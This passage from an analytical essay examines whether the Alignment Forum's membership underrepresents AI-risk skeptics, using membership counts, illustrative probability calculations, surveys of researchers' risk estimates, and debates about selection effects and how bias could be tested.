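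Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is harder to classify. He has long doubted that large language models are a path to general intelligence, and in March 2023 he wrote that he was not immediately worried about superintelligence. But he feared that companies would deploy unreliable AI everywhere, and that month he signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He disagreed with the pessimists largely about AI's capabilities.

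None of the four seems to have posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum under their own name. They may never have wanted to, and there seems to be no sign that any of them applied for membership.

### The counts

The broad definition includes anyone who holds at least one of the four views, as well as critics such as Marcus who mainly doubt AI's capabilities. The narrow one includes only people who have argued that alignment is probably easy, or that catastrophe from misaligned AI is too unlikely or too remote to deserve much attention. Pope, Belrose, Hanson, LeCun, Mitchell and Narayanan meet the narrow definition.

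| Definition of skeptic | People checked | Confirmed members | Unknown, but have participated | No trace of participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 14 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Narrow | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Moving Barak, Barnett or Marcus into the narrow group would add someone whose Forum membership is unknown or untraced, but the group would still include no confirmed Forum member. Shah would belong in it only if a 10 percent chance of extinction counted as too small to deserve attention, and he did not consider it too small.

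### No earlier list or count

A further search found no public list of members. The closest is the administrator's 2019 list of eight people, which includes only one of the fourteen skeptics, Shah.

Nobody seems to have counted the skeptics among the members. One participant in the discussion of Shah's interview had collected published estimates of AI risk, but complained that they were hard to compare because everyone defined "risk" differently. Another had gathered quotations from experts about human extinction. Neither collection was limited to forum members.

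A LessWrong user sorted alignment researchers into five groups by how they think about risk. People around MIRI expected doom, while a second group thought it more likely than not because of competition and interactions among many AI systems. A third group, which included Christiano, was more optimistic. The last two worked more closely with mainstream machine learning, and one of them typically worried more about people misusing AI than about misalignment. The user felt that the five groups were roughly the same size but warned that the division was very crude. It covers the whole field and does not show which researchers had joined the forum.

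## What would the number of skeptics among members show?

Even an exact count of the skeptics on the Alignment Forum would not show whether the forum excludes them. The count could be low because the forum refuses skeptics, but also because few of them do alignment research, few want to join, or few come to the moderators' attention. A few skeptical members would rule out a complete ban, but not a milder bias against skeptics.

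Nobody outside the team can count the skeptics among members yet, because membership is confirmed for only one of the fourteen well-known skeptics and unknown for the rest. But if the team published a list, people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Someone who argues from a low count that the forum excludes skeptics relies on four claims:

- Skeptics make up a fair share of the people whose alignment research is good enough for membership.
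- Qualified skeptics want to join as much as other qualified people do.
- Members and moderators notice skeptics' work as readily as anyone else's.
- Skeptics are nevertheless rare among the members.

If all four are true, only chance or the moderators' choice of whom to invite could explain why few members are skeptics. But if skeptics are rare among qualified people, less interested in joining or easier to overlook, the moderators could treat everyone alike and still admit few of them.

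Small differences at several steps can combine into a large difference in membership. Suppose half of all AI researchers are skeptics, and a skeptic is 70 percent as likely as anyone else to take each of four steps: doing alignment research, wanting to join, getting noticed and getting an invitation. A skeptic is then only 24 percent as likely to become a member (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and skeptics make up about 19 percent of the membership. If the moderators invited skeptics at the same rate as others but the first three steps stayed the same, that share would rise only to about 26 percent.

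### An example with 75 members

This example assumes that the forum has 75 members, the middle of the team's published range, and that 4 of them are skeptics. Whether 4 is surprisingly few depends on what share of the qualified candidates are skeptics. The table shows what would happen if the moderators chose members without regard to opinion.

| Skeptics among qualified candidates | Average number among 75 members | Chance of 4 or fewer |
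|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 7 or 8 | About 1 in 8 |
| 5% | About 4 | About 2 in 3 |

With 20 percent, chance is a very poor explanation for the low number. With 5 percent, the same number is perfectly ordinary.

These figures assume that each invitation was made independently, but invitations sometimes came in groups, for example around MIRI's summer programme. If people who attend the same event tend to share opinions, unusually high or low numbers of skeptics will be more common than the table shows.

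Even with 20 percent, the calculation does not show why skeptics are missing. Suppose there are 500 qualified candidates, 100 of them skeptics. If all 500 want to join, the moderators have invited 18 percent of the non-skeptics (71 of 400) but only 4 percent of the skeptics (4 of 100), which would be a heavy bias. But if only 284 of the non-skeptics and 16 of the skeptics want to join, the moderators could invite one in four from each group and end up with the same 71 and 4.

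### How many qualified people are skeptics?

Skeptics are common among AI researchers in general, but that is a poor guide to their share among people who could qualify. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, mostly from a single fellowship, and about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The size of the gap is therefore unreliable, though its direction is unsurprising. A commenter on the LessWrong post *No one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant* called this the "theologians mostly believe in God" problem, meaning that people who go into alignment research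 usually believed in the risk already.

The best evidence about the people the forum recruits from is a survey from May 2021. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, from the same six organisations that the forum's team had named at its launch. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The other was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

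Forty-four people replied, or about 38 percent. Their median answers were 20 percent to the question about research and 30 percent to the one about AI systems' behaviour, but individual answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put more than 10 percent on a claim much like the question about research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who named one of those employers and did technical or strategy research answered that question with more than 10 percent.

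The number of skeptics in this group depends heavily on the definition. If anyone who put the risk at or below 10 percent counts, 8 of the 19 were skeptics, and 75 members with the same mix of views would include about 32. If skeptics are only those who think the risk deserves little attention, there may have been hardly any, since all of these people had worked on it. One respondent expected very capable AI but still thought the danger was small, giving a 94 percent chance that people would build human-level AI and answering about 2 percent to both questions.

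Because the survey figure comes from only 19 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that knowing he thought the risk was high might have influenced some of them. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, and the survey did not ask about Alignment Forum membership.

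Surveys from 2026 do not fill the gap. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reported answers from 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent. Half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and none was below 5 percent. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median answer to most versions of a similar question about AI was 5 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The least worried leader was about as worried as a typical AI researcher, although the leaders' question covered every cause of disaster and not just AI.

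One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for already agreeing with certain ideas, then presented the survey results as the views of the field's leaders. Someone involved in the survey accepted that the organisers had selected guests this way and thought it reasonable for an event about existential risk, but said that attendees still had a wide range of views.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, also polled 14 researchers and a larger number of forum users. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* covers questions such as whether deceptive AI could hide from interpretability tools, but not how likely a catastrophe is. CaML called for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked Alignment Forum members, as a group, about AI risk.

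### Who wants to join?

People who doubt the risk may avoid projects that seem to take it for granted. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, reports that he read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Someone who turns down a survey for that reason is unlikely to apply to join the Alignment Forum. He is only one person, but if many others declined for the same reason, the survey would also make AI researchers look more worried than they are.

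Others may have different priorities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a British survey in which only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. The other 97 percent aren't necessarily skeptics, since a person can take a risk seriously and worry more about something else. But people who worry more about other problems have less reason to join a forum about alignment.

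A group can also be much more worried than AI researchers are without anyone turning skeptics away. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their median answer was around 50 percent on a question adapted from the one that had produced a median of 5 percent among AI researchers. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also mentions changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys.

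Potential members may also misjudge how much the field agrees. In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that respondents generally did not expect human-level AI within five years, but wrongly thought their colleagues did. A skeptic could similarly underestimate how many people on the forum would agree with them, and stay away.

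### Whose work gets noticed?

Shah gave the most detailed account of what the forum's readers preferred. In a LessWrong discussion in 2019, he explained that they mostly shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he did not. He first called this "the MIRI viewpoint", then changed the name to "viewpoint X" because the connection with MIRI was only approximate. He associated it with:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI
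- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a score to every outcome so that an AI can pursue the highest
- an expectation that any idea should connect, step by step, to a complete solution
- a preference for exact precision over methods that still work when something goes slightly wrong
- a "security mindset", the habit of looking for every way a system might fail

Shah looked at about 20 of the forum's latest posts. Leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, he would have classified them all as coming from viewpoint X. He saw the same pattern in comments and votes. The part of his value learning series that explained his own view got fewer upvotes than most of the earlier parts, which he had written to help people with viewpoint X understand it.

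If Shah was right, authors with other research assumptions could have had trouble getting noticed. But those assumptions were not about the level of risk. A mathematician could accept all of viewpoint X and think the risk is low because a proof of safety seems achievable, while an engineer could reject it and expect a catastrophe because companies are careless. So even if twenty posts took viewpoint X, several of their authors could have been optimists. Shah also thought three of the five features were reasonable in moderation, and disagreed mainly with the emphasis on precision and utility functions.

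His classification was one person's judgement of a small sample, and the forum may have changed since. Another participant replied that many MIRI researchers no longer demanded a path to a complete solution, and Shah agreed that their writing showed this. By 2024, the researchers in AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, and less so about theory. Viewpoint X therefore probably has less influence on alignment research now, although the survey did not cover what the forum publishes or promotes.

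Shah's account also shows why counting members can be misleading. He was discouraged from taking part mainly because few people there held views close to his. He expected to learn little from critics who wanted precision, but would still feel obliged to answer them. Instead, he talked with people at CHAI who shared or at least understood his view. When he and Turner moved a disagreement to private chat, he estimated that they came to understand each other about five times faster. Shah planned to keep posting, but another member in his position might stop and still appear on the list.

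Someone asked whether the forum should recruit more researchers with other viewpoints. Shah said this would help him personally, but he wasn't sure it was a good idea overall, because he already found discussion between viewpoints difficult. He also knew of machine learning researchers who avoided viewpoint X because they thought arguing with it was unproductive. Those researchers would be missing from the forum even though they cared about AI safety.

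### Do a few skeptical members prove that the forum is open?

In the example with 100 skeptical candidates who all want to join, four become members even though the moderators invite other people at more than four times the rate. The Forum could therefore have a few skeptical members even if its moderators were severely biased against skeptics.

The moderators might have admitted the four as exceptions because they were already well known or had friends on the team. The four might also have become skeptics after joining, in which case the moderators never had to decide whether to invite a skeptic. A useful count would record what each person believed when invited.

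Skeptical members might also agree with the others about almost everything except the final probability. Their membership would show that the forum tolerates lower estimates, but not that it welcomes different ways of thinking about AI. Shah is better evidence of openness because he rejected several of the common assumptions and still had a moderator's powers. But he thought alignment research was valuable, so his case is weak evidence of how the moderators would treat someone who thought it was mostly a waste of time.

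A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* proposed another way to judge intellectual diversity: asking whether the Summit's organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought, such as MIRI's, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought the Summit had represented about half of these schools decently. The same question would be more informative about the Alignment Forum than a count of skeptics, because one determined critic can test a group's tolerance more than several mild optimists. A reader would still need to know whether absent critics had declined an invitation or never received one.

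### Why the best skeptical arguments may never get written

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in a 2023 essay on the EA Forum that if skeptics leave the field early, the remaining arguments will look more one-sided than they should. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put as much work into arguments against. He put the chance of doom at around 10 percent, and thought that anyone who put it at 70 or 80 percent within our lifetimes was probably wrong.

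The essay quotes a discussion among Samotsvety's forecasters that compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, so a fair-minded visitor will find that the defenders have an answer to every common objection. Likewise, someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is one in a million will probably work on something else. People who have studied the subject for years will be able to answer that person's quick objections, which might have been much stronger with years of work behind them. Another forecaster remarked that naming Shah as a skeptic shows how far the discussion has moved from what informed people elsewhere believe.

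The claim is only that winning most of the debates is weak evidence when one side has done most of the preparation, not that the arguments for AI risk are wrong. One of the forecasters pointed out that defenders of evolution once had similarly thorough answers to creationists, and the defenders were right. Sempere also acknowledged that he was partly reacting to a community he had known between 2016 and 2019, whose old views perhaps nobody still held.

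An employee who worked on MIRI's research communications gave the fullest reply. The employee wrote that people had argued about AI risk for decades, so anyone who looked could find the main points on both sides. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry, the imbalance would matter much less after a thousand arguments than after ten. The employee concluded that readers should judge the arguments themselves instead of discounting them because of who wrote them.

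The employee also thought social pressure mostly worked in the other direction. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on existential risk, and have professional reasons to say their field is safe. MIRI began by aiming to build advanced AI quickly and became worried only later. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy.

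Sempere answered that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying people to find MIRI's mistakes. He thought the balance of arguments could be distorted even if MIRI was honest, just as medieval scholars could write many proofs of God without a conspiracy. Readers can check an argument in front of them, as the employee said, but not one that nobody has developed. The employee also conceded that efforts to find arguments against the risk had been shallower, which was much of Sempere's point.

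Field's survey fits both explanations. Experts who knew less about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation, were somewhat more likely to think the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (0.23). Field suggested that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who find the subject unconvincing may also leave before they learn its vocabulary. Participants' opinions barely changed after they read one of four short texts, chosen at random, though years of study could have a different effect from a few minutes of reading.

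If Sempere is right, a shortage of skeptics on the forum would say little about how good their arguments could be.

### What records would allow a real test?

The moderators' decisions could be tested if the team had kept, and was willing to share, a few kinds of record:

- everyone the moderators considered for membership, including applicants who never got an answer, with the date and outcome
- each person's papers, posts and references at the time
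- what each person had said about the level of risk before the decision
- every submission to the review queue, with the decision and the reason
- which member or moderator promoted each LessWrong post or comment

Researchers could then compare skeptics with other candidates who had similar records, without publishing any names. Interviews with qualified people who never sought membership would help show whether they lacked interest or feared rejection.

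Comparing only skeptics and other people with equal Alignment Forum karma could make the moderators look fair while hiding bias in the votes. If members vote against skeptical work because of its conclusions, a skeptic has to produce better work than someone else to reach the same score.

The moderators may also have made too few membership decisions for a clear answer. If they had considered only ten skeptics and fairly given each an 18 percent chance of an invitation, there would still be about a one in seven chance that none were invited. The review queue might provide more cases.

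An experiment could test for bias without old records. Researchers could write pairs of posts with equally good evidence and reasoning, one concluding that a risk is high and the other that it is low. Each member or moderator would read one version, chosen at random, and say whether they would promote it and whether they would want its author to join. If they consistently preferred the alarming versions, that would be direct evidence of bias against skeptical conclusions.
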